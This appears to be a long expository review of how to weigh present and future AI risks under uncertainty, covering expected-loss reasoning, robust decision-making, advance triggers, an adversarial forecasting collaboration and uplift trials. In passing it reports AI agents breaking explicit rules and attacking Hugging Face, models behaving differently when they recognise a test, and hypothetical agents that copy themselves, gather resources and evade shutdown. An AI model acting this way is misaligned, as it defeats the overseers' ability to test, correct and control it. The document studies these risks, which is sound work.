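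Finally, a measure can itself cause harm. A pause in AI development might delay useful medicines or help less careful developers catch up. Suppose there is a 60% chance that a pause would cut the risk by a tenth and a 40% chance that it would raise the risk by a tenth. On average it would cut the risk by only 2%, so the potential loss would have to be five times larger to justify the pause than if the pause were certain to cut the risk by a tenth.

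### "Too speculative to act on"

Some critics reject action on future AI risks because they consider the risks too speculative. In September 2026, Oren Etzioni told Broad and Metz that "we are very far away" from an AI that escapes and kills millions, and that he would worry about an escaped virus instead. He may be right about the virus, but a government can guard against both, so whether a measure against AI risks is worthwhile depends on its own benefits and drawbacks.

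A critic who calls a risk speculative might mean that it is improbable or that the evidence about it is weak. If the critic means improbable, the rule sets a threshold. A measure that costs $1 billion and prevents 10% of a $100 trillion loss is worth having unless the chance of the loss is below 0.01%. If the critic means that the evidence is weak, then it is also too weak to show that the chance is below 0.01%. *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* counts it as a mistake to treat "we don't know" as permission to carry on as usual. Mekelberg similarly argues in *AI should be about humans harnessing machines* that a person might leave her umbrella at home when the chance of rain is 10%, but that a 10% chance of extinction should at least make her stop and assess the danger.

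The objection is much stronger against sweeping and expensive measures. The remedies for a future risk are often as speculative as the risk, so r may be close to zero, and C may be enormous. *p(Doom) Is Stupid*, in Breakthrough Journal, recommends tracing the steps by which AI could cause a disaster. It reports from experience with environmental disputes that the measures needed are usually more readily available and less sweeping than people on either side suppose. For example, a government worried about rogue agents could start by securing its power grid, which would also help against human hackers.

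Homeland Security Newswire offers the Manhattan Project as a model. In 1942, scientists wondered whether an atomic explosion could ignite the atmosphere. They calculated that the atmosphere would lose heat too quickly, and tested the bomb in 1945. The example supports investigating extreme claims carefully, but it is poor support for continuing to develop AI in the meantime. The physicists used equations they trusted to show that the test was safe before they carried it out. No AI researcher has an equivalent calculation for a superintelligent machine.

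People who warn of danger can make the opposite mistake and treat false alarms as harmless. In *It's Time to Cry Wolf Over AI*, Friedman writes that he would rather be remembered as the boy who cried wolf when no wolf came than be eaten. In the fable, though, the wolf does come, and nobody helps because of the earlier false alarms. False alarms do harm, and that harm should be counted in C.

### "Dwarfed by scale"

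Others instead dismiss present harms as negligible because future ones could be much larger. *Mitigating the risk of extinction ought to be an overriding priority* (2026), an essay published by Imagining the Digital Future, holds that all other efforts at resilience are meaningless if humanity goes extinct. Tegmark made the same case when he remarked that nothing else would matter after extinction.

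The rule doesn't support this conclusion. Suppose the council could spend £200,000 on changes that would prevent half of the £4 million that women lose to its hiring software. If the discrimination is certain, the changes would save women £2 million, ten times their cost, so they would be worth making whatever the chance of extinction in 2040.

The comparison with extinction matters only if the two measures compete for the same money. Even then, a donor needs to know how much good the next million pounds would do in each field, not just how large each problem is. That amount usually falls as spending rises, because the best projects get money first. A donor who cares mainly about extinction may still do more good by funding a hiring audit if the remaining safety projects have almost no chance of working. If one of those projects could clearly reduce the risk, funding it might do more good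 than the audit.

A person who cares only about the largest disasters also has reasons to look beyond AI. *The problem with P(doom)* (Harford, 2026) describes the Automatic AI Risks Outlook, in which automated forecasters estimate the chance of disasters of different sizes. They put the chance of a catastrophe from any cause by 2050 at 8.5%, and the chance that AI kills about a billion people by then at less than 5%. If both forecasts define catastrophe the same way, at least 3.5 percentage points of the risk come from nuclear war, pandemics and other causes. Harford worries that attention to AI distracts people from these risks. He also notes that smaller losses are easier to observe and may provide evidence about larger ones, so work on present harms could improve estimates of future ones.

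### Whether to wait for better evidence

The Collingridge dilemma, from David Collingridge's *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), is that people can see a technology's effects clearly only once it has become hard to change. For example, a city can easily choose different hiring software before it signs a contract, but five years later its staff, its records and local employers may all depend on the system. Collingridge recommended making decisions whose mistakes can be found quickly and undone easily, rather than trying to predict better.

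The *International AI Safety Report* described an "evidence dilemma" for AI in its first full edition, in January 2025. Governments that act before they have strong evidence may adopt unnecessary or ineffective measures, but if they wait, a sudden advance may leave them no time to respond. Collingridge was concerned with technologies that become hard to remove, whereas the evidence dilemma also covers harm that happens before anyone depends on the technology.

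A simple calculation shows when waiting for more evidence is better than acting now. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a danger is real, and that if it is, a $1 billion measure would prevent $5 billion of harm. Acting now has an expected benefit of $2.5 billion, for a net gain of $1.5 billion. If a year of research would settle the question, the government could wait and pay only if the danger turned out to be real, for an expected net gain of $2 billion. But the measure might be less effective after a year, because some of the harm had already happened or the technology was harder to change. If the delay lost more than a fifth of the measure's benefits, acting now would be better. It would also be better if the research was unlikely to settle the question.

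Geoffrey Irving, a former chief scientist of the UK's AI Security Institute, does not expect people to settle the basic debates about AI before it is too late to change course, and he wants AI development to pause now. In *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, an essay in Time, Irving (2026) put the chance that smarter-than-human AI kills everyone at about 50%. He said the number was not meant to be precise and reflected how many of those debates remain unresolved.

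Unresolved debates do not by themselves make 50% a reasonable estimate. If four independent events each have a 50% chance, a catastrophe that requires all four has a probability of about 6%, while one that requires any one of them has a probability of about 94%. Irving's case for action would still hold at a much lower probability. To justify a measure that prevents a tenth of the risk, the loss from the catastrophe must exceed 20 times the measure's cost at a probability of 50%, or 160 times at 6%, and extinction would exceed both thresholds. His case for a pause is weaker on whether a pause would work and whether it would cause harm of its own.

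His claim that answers will come too late is also only partly right so far. The Hugging Face incident showed that agents would break explicit rules outside a staged experiment, and the damage was limited. It did not show whether agents would seek lasting power over people, and it might not be possible to find that out without harm.

*One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026) gives a different reason to act early, which is partly to keep the option of acting later. Paul Christiano, who led safety work at the US government's main AI agency, thinks developers should probably slow down now until they have the security and governance to slow down sharply later. Like Irving, he compares the risk to a coin flip, but his estimate is for a world that builds AI as fast and as easily as it can.

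Governments have reached opposite conclusions under the same uncertainty. *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, has called for guardrails on AI. He told lawmakers that the AI Security Institute believes, without being certain, that AI's abilities could outpace people's ability to control them. President Trump has dismissed international guardrails and prioritizes winning the AI race against China. Inductive risk may explain part of the difference, since a government that greatly fears losing a race will demand more evidence before it slows down.

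### When demands for evidence cause delay

California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed an AI safety bill in 2024, saying that regulation had to be based on empirical evidence. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, argue that such demands can make the evidence harder to get. Companies hold much of the relevant information and have little reason to publish it. After Microsoft's Bing chatbot threatened some users in 2023, the company fixed the problem but never published a report on what went wrong. Lawyers also advise firms not to put dangers in writing, because a court might later see the documents.

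Casper and colleagues think the available evidence is biased in other ways too. Researchers tend to study effects that are easy to measure, and years without an accident can create false confidence. The space shuttle Challenger flew nine successful missions before it exploded in 1986. Industries have used doubts about evidence to delay regulation before. In 1965, a cancer doctor told the US Congress not to act on tobacco without "reasonably positive evidence".

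Campaigners against present harms are also asked for more evidence. Casper and colleagues quote Jacob Helberg, then a senior adviser at a Stanford centre, who dismissed AI discrimination as a problem that "really doesn't exist", saying there had been no massive evidence of it. Obermeyer and colleagues had already published their study of racial bias in the health-care algorithm in 2019. A critic can always ask for more evidence, so anyone who asks for it should say how much would be enough.

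Casper and colleagues propose separating two types of regulation. *Substantive* regulation limits what developers can do with AI, for example by banning a use. *Process* regulation governs how they do it, for example by requiring them to report serious incidents. Weak evidence can be a good reason to delay a ban, but it is a reason to introduce incident reporting sooner. They list 15 process measures, including registration of advanced models, independent risk assessments and protection for whistleblowers. By their count in February 2025, the European Union had fully adopted nine and the UK one.

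Their argument is persuasive for cheap measures, but they assert, without measuring it, that the burden on companies is light. Their history is also selective, because it includes cases like tobacco, where companies were wrong to demand delay, but leaves out alarms that proved false. Many of the 15 measures apply to the developers of advanced models, so they would not have required Barcelona's employment service to record why its analysts left women off a shortlist.

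One of the paper's main targets was a 2024 essay in which Rishi Bommasani and 16 others said that risks should meet a high standard of evidence before governments adopt "highly committal" policies. Casper and colleagues complained that the essay did not disclose five of its authors' ties to AI companies. The complaint is fair, but it doesn't show that the essay was wrong. In *Advancing science- and evidence-based AI policy*, published in *Science* in 2025, Bommasani and a larger group argued that policy should help to produce evidence as well as respond to it, through testing before release, more openness from companies, legal protection for outside researchers and monitoring of harms after release.

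The two groups now agree that companies should be required to reveal more and that outsiders should test models. They differ mainly over how much evidence should come before a costly restriction, which is a disagreement about inductive risk. *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025) proposes that NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, find out what researchers agree on. Producing evidence also costs money. Associated Press reports that the US counterpart of Britain's AI Security Institute receives about $10 million a year, roughly an eighth of the British budget.

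### Preparing to recover

Narayanan co-wrote the *Science* article. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), he and Kapoor argue that AI will probably spread through society over decades, as electricity did, and that governments should prefer *resilience*, which means limiting the damage from whatever goes wrong and recovering quickly. For example, better protection against fraudulent emails helps whether a person or any AI model wrote them. Narayanan and Kapoor oppose restricting powerful models to a few trusted developers, partly because a failure at one developer could then affect everyone.

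Resilience suits many of the present harms that researchers study, and it would weaken the chain of shocks that Kasirzadeh describes. Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, argues that it should be a core element of national AI strategy. But society cannot recover from extinction, so a government that relies on resilience alone is assuming that an irreversible catastrophe is very unlikely, or at least that several smaller failures would come first. Narayanan and Kapoor defend that assumption by arguing that technologies spread slowly. Their position therefore also depends on a judgement about p, even though they reject numerical estimates of it.

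### Robust decision-making

Robust decision-making is a method for choosing a policy when people can't agree on the probabilities. An analyst lists possible policies, calculates how each would perform in many futures, finds the futures in which each one fails, and revises the policies to fix their weaknesses. Lempert (2019), in *Robust Decision Making (RDM)*, says the method uses computers to make better decisions rather than better predictions. Planners on the Colorado River have used it to prepare for water shortages.

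Suppose a government has to decide whether AI agents may run its power grid. It could wait and see, ban the agents, or license them on condition that operators report accidents. The table gives invented costs in billions of dollars for three possible futures. A real study might use thousands of futures.

| Policy | Few accidents | Many small accidents | Sudden severe failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 0 | 30 | 400 |
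| Ban | 40 | 50 | 60 |
| License | 5 | 12 | 150 |
| License and keep manual controls | 8 | 14 | 70 |

Analysts often compare policies by *regret*, which is how much more a policy costs in a given future than the best policy for that future. Among the first three policies, waiting has a maximum regret of $340 billion, because in a severe failure it costs $400 billion and a ban costs $60 billion. The maximum is $90 billion for licensing and $40 billion for a ban. Licensing does well except in a severe failure, when operators cannot take over from the agents in time, so the analyst adds a requirement to keep manual controls and practise using them. The revised policy is never the cheapest, but its maximum regret is $10 billion.

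The analyst can then work out which beliefs would justify another policy. A ban is better than the revised policy only if a severe failure is more than about 76% likely. Waiting is better only if both types of accident are unlikely. Plain licensing is better only if a severe failure is less than about 4% likely, because manual controls cost an extra $2–3 billion in the other two futures. Someone who gives a severe failure a 20% chance should choose the revised policy. Someone who gives it a 0.12% chance should choose plain licensing if she thinks many small accidents are more than about 20% likely, and otherwise wait. A worried person and a sceptic can therefore both support licensing even if they disagree about manual controls, and evidence about present accidents helps to determine whether the sceptic does.

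The method can't test a policy against a future that nobody thought to include. Analysts still have to put prices on disputed losses, and if one future includes extinction, its cost may outweigh those of all the others. Ord's list of mistakes also includes choosing a plan that minimises regret instead of one that does the most good. In the table, for instance, the revised policy wastes $8 billion if there are few accidents, and a government confident of that future would do better to wait. Water supply models also draw on long records, which models of AI's effects on society lack.

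*Making Good Decisions Without Predictions* (Lempert, Popper and colleagues, 2013) recommended the approach for deeply uncertain futures in general, and others have since proposed it for AI. *Tactical and operational exploratory modeling for AI*, a post on LessWrong, suggests generating thousands of scenarios and looking for policies that do well in almost all of them. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (2026) offers a more practical use. Governments already list the abilities, such as emergency communications, that they would need in national emergencies, and the paper proposes doing the same for a broad set of AI crises. No government could afford everything on the list, so each should give priority to abilities that would help in many futures and to cheap protection against the worst ones, and revisit its choices when conditions pass thresholds agreed in advance.

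Lempert (2025), in *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty and the Great Acceleration*, also expects the process to help people talk to each other, because it uses several models and involves the public in the analysis. An auditor and a forecaster could each add the futures they worry about to the same analysis and see which policies work in both sets.

### Precaution and triggers

Precaution is a simpler approach. The 1992 Rio Declaration on the environment says that a lack of full scientific certainty should not be a reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. This mild version fits the expected-loss rule well because it rejects the "too speculative" objection but still requires a measure to be worth its cost. Stricter versions put the burden of proof on whoever wants to go ahead. A government that cared only about the worst case would ban AI agents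 from its power grid, because a ban costs $10 billion less than the revised policy in a severe failure, but the ban would cost at least $32 billion more in the other two futures. Strict precaution also gives no clear guidance when the precaution itself might cause a disaster.

Another approach is for a developer or government to commit in advance to add safeguards or stop if a test shows that a model has a particular ability, as in the frontier safety frameworks that AI companies publish. People who disagree about whether the ability will ever appear can still agree on what to do if it does, and nobody has to adopt the strictest measures until a test result justifies them. Sarma and colleagues suggest tying triggers to observable events, such as an AI system completing software projects that take several weeks, or AI automating more than half of AI research. *Governing frontier general-purpose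 AI in the public sector* (2026) similarly recommends conditional controls for public bodies, with regular revision, so that policy does not depend on one forecast.

A trigger works only if the test can detect the event. METR's current tasks, for example, are too short to confirm that a system can do several weeks of work. A model may also behave differently when it recognises a test. Even a clear result is useful only if the response is strong enough. OpenAI paused some tests after its warning in June 2026, but that did not prevent the attack on Hugging Face.

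A company that writes its own triggers can remove them, as OpenAI did when it dropped persuasion from its risk framework. Publishing the triggers and letting an outside body decide when a model has crossed one would make them harder to remove. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (2025) recommends giving policymakers the resources to act early and to scale up their response. Without those resources, even a well-chosen trigger may achieve little.

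Triggers could apply to present harms too. The council could agree to suspend its hiring software whenever the ratio of women's selection rate to men's fell below 0.8, the old American guideline. A similar rule would have required Barcelona's employment service to investigate its shortlists for full-time jobs long before anyone knew whether the platform or the analysts were responsible.

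## What happens when people who disagree work through it together?

In an *adversarial collaboration*, people who disagree about a subject study it together. They describe each other's views fairly and agree in advance on what evidence should change their minds. The Forecasting Research Institute organised one in April and May 2023 for 22 people who disagreed about whether AI would destroy humanity. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) reported that eight weeks of discussion had moved the two sides only slightly. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues published a peer-reviewed paper on the project, *Belief updating in AI-risk debates*, in *Risk Analysis* in 2025.

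### Eight weeks of discussion

The institute chose 11 "sceptics", nine superforecasters and two experts, from its 2022 forecasting tournament. All had given AI less than a 1% chance of causing extinction by 2100. The 11 "concerned" participants were AI safety researchers and generalist researchers who knew the subject well, and the institute expected them to put the risk of catastrophe above 10%. To find them, it started with recommendations from staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project.

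The institute did not recruit AI ethics researchers as a group. Both sides were forecasting the distant future, so the project is only indirect evidence of how someone who audits hiring systems and someone who studies loss of control over AI would work through their disagreements.

Participants estimated the chance that AI would cause an "existential catastrophe" by 2100. The term meant either extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years, with fewer than a million people alive or a world economy smaller than $1 trillion a year. This strict definition excludes a future in which AI systems take permanent control but leave most people alive and fairly prosperous.

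The sceptics first read a series of essays on why this century might be decisive, and most of them questioned outside experts in three seminars. Both groups argued on a private forum. Every two weeks, each participant had a call with someone from the other group to summarise each other's views and look for the points on which their disagreement depended. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

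The concerned group's median estimate fell from 25% to 20%, and the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. Five sceptics raised their estimates, four lowered them and one corrected a typing error. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates and none raised them, but three of the six said they did so because governments and the public were taking AI risk more seriously after the release of GPT-4. Some of the small convergence therefore came from the news rather than the discussions.

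### How to score a crux

The participants and organisers came up with about 250 possible cruxes, most of them questions that would have an answer by 2030. Participants spent about ten minutes forecasting each of the 33 most promising, and about an hour on each of four more detailed questions.

Suppose a forecaster gives a catastrophe a 10% chance. She thinks a crux has a 30% chance of resolving "yes", and that a "yes" would raise her forecast to 20%. Her forecast after a "no" follows from these numbers, because her two possible forecasts, weighted by how likely each is, must average 10%:

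0.3 × 20% + 0.7 × *x* = 10%, so *x* ≈ 5.7%

She has a 30% chance of moving up 10 points and a 70% chance of moving down 4.3, so the average size of her shift is 6 points. The larger this average, the more she expects to learn from the answer. The answer to a crux can also leave a forecast unchanged. In an example from the Forecasting Research Institute, a sceptic gave a 15% chance that a cyberattack would kill or injure at least 100 people by 2030. Her estimate of the risk from AI was 3% whether or not this happened, so the question scored zero.

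Rosenberg and colleagues call their score the *value of information*. They wanted a move from 0.1% to 0.2% to count for more than a move from 15% to 18%, so they used logarithms instead of percentage points. Their published examples fit a standard measure of uncertainty called entropy:

H(p) = −p log₁₀ p − (1 − p) log₁₀(1 − p)

Entropy is zero when a forecaster is certain and highest when she says 50%. The value of information is her current entropy minus the entropy she expects to have after learning the answer to the crux. In the example above, it is 0.1412 − 0.1318 = 0.0094. Learning whether the catastrophe will happen would remove all 0.1412, so learning the answer to the crux is worth 6.7% as much.

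Dramatic events can score low because they are unlikely. A different event that would raise the same forecaster's estimate from 10% to 50%, but had only a 1% chance of happening, would be worth 1.6% as much as the oracle. Rosenberg and colleagues call such events "red flags" and list them separately.

A second score, the *value of discrimination*, measures whether an answer would bring two people closer together. For forecasts p and q, the examples fit this measure of disagreement:

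D = (p − q) × [log(p / (1 − p)) − log(q / (1 − q))]

The score is the current D minus the D expected after the answer. A positive score means the two people are expected to end up closer, and a negative score means further apart.

The report illustrates this with two participants it calls Blake and Yael, and the question of whether METR or a similar evaluation group will find by the end of 2030 that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and evade shutdown.

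| | Blake (sceptic) | Yael (concerned) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of "yes" | 15% | 31.5% | |
| Risk of catastrophe now | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 points |
| Risk if "yes" | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 points |
| Risk if "no" | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 points |

The calculation combines their two estimates into a 22% chance of "yes" and predicts that learning the answer will reduce their disagreement by 5.35%. Rosenberg and colleagues convert this to 1.2 percentage points, though weighting the two gaps directly gives about 1.0.

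Even this small convergence occurs only because the calculation uses the blended estimate of the chance of "yes", which is lower than Yael's. She does not expect her own forecast to change on average, since no consistent forecaster can. If METR did find these abilities, she and Blake would be further apart than before.

### The questions that would change minds

METR's question narrowed the disagreement between the groups more than any other. It was the best available crux for 49 of the 121 possible pairs of a sceptic and a concerned participant, counting its ten-minute and hour-long versions together. The table shows what the median member of each group expected to think after each of several answers.

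| Question, to be answered by 2030 | Concerned: chance of "yes" | Their risk if yes / no | Sceptics: chance of "yes" | Their risk if yes / no |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR or a similar group finds the three abilities | 25% | 25% / 22.8% | 1% | 1% / 0.1% |
| Three of five named alignment researchers halve their estimates of the risk | 20% | 6% / 32.4% | 3% | 0.1% / 0.1% |
| The median superforecaster puts extinction from AI at 5% or more | 30% | 28% / 16.7% | 5% | 1% / 0.02% |
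| Two major powers declare war for at least a year | 11.5% | 40% / 18.9% | 2% | 0.2% / 0.12% |
| The US economy grows by at least 4% a year | 25% | 25% / 25% | 10% | 0.1% / 0.1% |

(Each figure is a separate median, so the figures in a row need not be consistent with one another.)

Each group would learn most from people like themselves changing their minds. The median sceptic would ignore it if alignment researchers changed their minds, so learning whether they had would probably push the groups further apart. Participants probably meant that they would take a change of mind among people whose reasoning they trusted as a sign of good new evidence, not that they would copy their peers.

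The sceptics' small changes to their estimates do not necessarily mean they were stubborn. Someone who puts a risk at 0.1% would be inconsistent if she also saw more than a 10% chance that she would later put it at 1% or higher. If she expected to be persuaded, she should already have raised her estimate.

Another crux asked whether developers would try to disable or destroy an AI system that cost at least $10 million after it showed "power-seeking behavior". Qualifying behaviours include autonomous hacking, so the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 probably meets that part of the condition. Whether OpenAI's later pauses count as disabling a system is debatable. The median sceptic had given "yes" a 5% chance, but a clear "yes" would have raised her estimate of the risk only to 0.2%.

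However, people may not react as they predict. When concerned participants spent ten minutes on a question about AI killing people in two incidents of increasing size, their median forecast was that this would raise the risk to 37%. When they spent an hour on a more detailed version, their median forecast was 17%, below their starting estimate. They also expected most new policies to make little difference to their forecasts, but three of them lowered their forecasts during the project because of the political response to AI.

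### Four explanations for the disagreement

Rosenberg and colleagues tested four explanations. The first was that the two groups had not understood each other. At the end, they asked everyone for the three best arguments on each side, and found that each group could describe the other's case well. They call this both "moderate evidence" and "strong evidence" against the explanation. "Moderate" seems right, because the organisers judged the summaries themselves. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's online summary also noted that the sceptics had left out the first argument on the concerned group's own list, that humanity will survive only if many things go right.

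The second explanation was that participants expected different things to happen by 2030. The cruxes scored low, which suggests that these differences account for little of the gap, although participants never said how they would react if several surprising things happened together.

The third explanation, that the groups had different expectations for the long term, had more support. Both groups thought AI would probably outperform people in more than 95% of economically important fields by 2100, with a median probability of 90% among the sceptics and 88% among the concerned. But the concerned group expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2045, while the sceptics expected this in 2450. Sceptics thought that many important tasks might still need people, that robots would improve slowly, and that society might choose not to use the most powerful systems.

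The groups were also closer when they considered a wider range of disasters, including the loss of half the world's population and a severe fall in human well-being:

| When a severe outcome happens | Concerned | Sceptics |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| At any time in the next thousand years | 40% | 30% |

(The sceptics' first three figures add up to more than 30% because each is a separate median.)

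The sceptics were more worried than the concerned group about one outcome, giving a 4% chance, compared with 2%, that people misusing AI would cause a severe fall in human well-being by 2100. Researchers would have missed this if they had asked only about extinction. Nobody can reliably forecast the year 3023, so the agreement over a thousand years shows more about the participants' outlook than about the risk.

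The fourth explanation was that the groups saw the world differently. Sceptics expected change to be slow and distrusted long chains of theoretical argument. The concerned group started from the observation that a more intelligent species has often been fatal for others when it arrived, as when humans wiped out many large mammals. Both agreed that extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence, but they disagreed about whether the extraordinary claim was that AI would kill everyone or that humanity would survive alongside something smarter.

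Another reader of the summary suggested that the concerned group might have no special liking for theory, since anyone who predicts a break with the past has to explain why it will happen, while a sceptic can point to the historical record. The project's results don't distinguish between these possibilities, because it did not test whether the same people also trusted long arguments on other subjects.

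### What podcast guests disagree about

An adversarial collaboration takes months and needs volunteers. Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, instead used language models to analyse public arguments. They took 491 episodes of the Lex Fridman Podcast, an interview series often about AI, and had the models break each guest's case into a conclusion and its premises. There were five types of premise: current facts, forecasts, causes, values and definitions. Two models did each task independently, and a third compared their answers and made the final decision.

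The models then paired every optimistic conclusion about a risk with every pessimistic one from a different speaker, and searched for points where the two arguments could not both be right. They separated "root" disagreements from those that would disappear if a root were resolved.

| Type of root disagreement | Existential risk | Jobs | Human relationships |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causes | 40.1% | 37.8% | 42.3% |
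| Forecasts | 25.7% | 47.8% | 10.7% |
| Current facts | 19.0% | 7.5% | 6.9% |
| Values | 11.1% | 6.7% | 33.4% |

(Definitions make up the rest.)

Sam Altman of OpenAI and the investor Ray Dalio both expect AI to eliminate jobs. They disagree about whether the gains will spread widely and whether the labour market will adjust without government help, which are causal questions. They also disagree about how much society owes the people who lose out, which is a question of values. Eugenia Kuyda, who founded the chatbot company Replika, argues that AI companions reduce loneliness. The neuroscientist Andrew Huberman thinks real human contact is better, but he does not dispute her measurements, so another trial showing that lonely users felt less lonely would not settle their disagreement.

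The mix of disagreements therefore varies with the type of risk, and so does the kind of work that might help. Forecasts can be checked later, causal claims can be tested, and differences over values call for negotiation. The large role of forecasts in the debate about jobs is well supported, but the apparent importance of values in the debate about relationships is less certain because it rests on only 65 optimistic and pessimistic conclusions. Guests also mentioned values more often in that debate, and once Koçak and colleagues allowed for this, the excess was not statistically significant.

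Many apparent opponents did not contradict each other. The models classified 82% of the paired conclusions on existential risk as directly conflicting, but only 37% on jobs and 26% on relationships. For example, one guest may say that chatbots comfort isolated people and another that they tempt teenagers away from friends, and both can be right.

One host chose the guests, most of whom are prominent, so the percentages may not describe researchers in general. Speakers also left many premises unstated, including 42.5% of those about values, and the models had to infer them. Two doctoral students accepted 196 of 200 extracted arguments without reservation, but this check covered the summaries of individual speakers, not the models' classification of disagreements.

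Koçak and colleagues cite the 2023 collaboration as independent support for their view that disputes about AI risk are mainly about causes and forecasts. That support is weaker than it sounds, because Rosenberg and colleagues asked participants how likely a catastrophe was, a question unlikely to reveal differences in values. Neither study examined whether present harms or future risks deserve more attention. Values probably matter more to that question, since the answer depends partly on how much weight people give to future generations.

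### Rival forecasters on common ground

Some of the best-known opponents in the debate have tried writing down what they agree on. Kokotajlo, Lifland and a co-author of their AI 2027 scenario wrote *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (*Asterisk*, 2025) with Narayanan and Kapoor, who expect AI to spread gradually.

They agreed that AI would behave like a normal technology until "strong AGI" arrived, and that strong AGI would not be normal if it arrived soon. By strong AGI they meant roughly a system that matches people at almost all intellectual work. They expected AI to be at least as important as the internet. They also agreed that nobody had solved alignment, and that AI systems should not control critical infrastructure. On policy, they supported transparency, outside audits and more government capacity to track what AI companies do. They thought it would be bad for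 a company to automate its own research and race ahead in secret.

Both groups also expected AI to reach the top of most existing benchmarks soon while possibly still failing at everyday tasks. Further record scores therefore cannot settle their dispute. Their original essays do imply different answers to other questions:

| What to observe | Closer to *AI 2027* | Closer to *AI as Normal Technology* |
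|---|---|---|
| Pace of AI research once AI does most of the work | Speeds up several times over within months | Stays limited by experiments, data and computing power |
| Use of new abilities in the economy | Spreads quickly, with little reorganisation | Takes years or decades |
| Human control of more capable systems | Becomes much harder to maintain | Remains possible with ordinary security and supervision |

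The first of these would happen largely inside AI companies, so outsiders could miss it without the transparency that both groups support. No one can test it until AI does most of the research. If that doesn't happen until 2035, Narayanan and Kapoor will have been closer on timing, but what happens next will still be unknown.

### Backing one policy for different reasons

People can act together without settling such questions. One sceptic in the 2023 project thought the policy response should be the same whether AI had a 1% or a 25% chance of killing most of humanity, because "both forecasts easily cross the threshold of being 'too damn high'".

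The legal scholar Cass Sunstein used the term *incompletely theorized agreement* for cases where people agree on a particular decision and leave their deeper reasons unresolved. Stix and Maas proposed in 2021 that researchers on present harms and future risks make such agreements on AI policy.

Researchers who study present harms and those who study future risks could plausibly both support a law requiring companies to report serious AI incidents. A researcher on discrimination might support it because she needs to know how often hiring software goes wrong. A researcher on loss of control might support it to get early warning of agents that evade their restrictions. Neither has to accept the other's view of extinction risk, and they would have more influence over lawmakers together.

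They could still disagree about what counts as "serious". The first researcher would want to include a shortlisting gap that affected thousands of women, even if no single event caused it. The second would want to include an agent's failed attempt to copy itself out of a test, even if it harmed nobody. A law that covered only events causing death or major financial loss might exclude both cases, and each researcher would have put political effort into a database she couldn't use.

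They could find this out early if, before endorsing the law, they each sorted the same 20 invented incidents on their own. If they disagreed about eight of them, they would know they had agreed on a phrase but not yet on a policy. They could then widen the definition or write separate reporting rules for the two kinds of incident.

Disagreements about priorities also tend to reappear when money is short. If the regulator could afford only ten investigators, the researchers would have to decide how many should look into hiring software and how many into escaped agents. An agreement can also outlast the reasons for it. If reports of discrimination turned out to be useful but reports about agents did not, supporters who had never discussed their reasons might keep both requirements just to hold the coalition together. They could reduce that risk by stating at the start what each expects the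 reports to reveal and setting a date to check whether they did.

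## Which methods produce findings both sides can use?

Researchers on both sides can use a finding that is based on observation and relevant to a future harm. Such findings can come from controlled trials, early signs named in advance, scenarios written with affected people, and incident records detailed enough to show whether forecasts were correct. Researchers could apply all four methods to the claim that emotional reliance on chatbots will erode people's control over their decisions.

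Both sides have reasons to study this claim. Lawsuits have already followed the deaths of young chatbot users, and some foresight researchers expect *gradual disempowerment*, in which AI takes over so many roles in the economy and culture that people lose influence over both.

Nobody could disprove the claim as it stands, because it has no date and no measure of control. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) helps by defining loss of control in a situation as the extent to which people's beliefs are inaccurate, their value judgements are not really their own, or their actions conflict with their values. Losing a skill does not always mean losing control, since someone who can no longer navigate by the stars can still use GPS to go where she wants. Taking advice doesn't always mean losing control either, so a study that only counted how often people followed a chatbot's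 suggestions would measure the wrong thing.

The claim could become this forecast: by the end of 2029, a trial will report that daily users who keep a warm, friendly chatbot for a year follow its poor advice at least five percentage points more often than users who switch to a more formal version. Advice is poor if it conflicts with priorities the user wrote down beforehand, and the test would involve only small sums of money. A user who follows good advice and rejects poor advice is still in control.

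### Testing a predicted harm in a trial

Researchers can test a predicted harm with an uplift trial, which measures how much AI improves people's performance on a task. They design a safe task that represents the harm, decide in advance what will count as success and how many participants they need, then randomly assign people to work with or without AI.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested the fear that AI could help novices make a dangerous virus. Between June and August 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience worked alone on tasks that resemble building a virus from its genetic sequence. Each had up to 39 four-hour sessions. All of them could use the internet, and half could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the safety filters that companies normally add.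 The staff who judged the results did not know which group each sample came from.

The core sequence had three tasks: growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus not known to cause disease. Four of the 77 people with AI completed all three (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%), a difference that could easily be due to chance. People with AI did better at growing cells (68.8% against 55.3%), though the difference narrowly missed statistical significance. The researchers also tracked 22 intermediate steps, and people with AI were more likely to reach each of them except one.

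Hong and colleagues then pooled the tasks in an analysis they had not planned before the trial. They estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The effect might therefore be anything from a reduction of about a quarter to more than a doubling.

The trial is good evidence against a very large effect from the models of mid-2025. Forecasters had expected 27% of the AI group to finish, or about 21 people, but only four did. But the trial can't rule out a smaller effect that would still matter. Hong and colleagues had planned for 18.8% of the internet group to finish, and so few did that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

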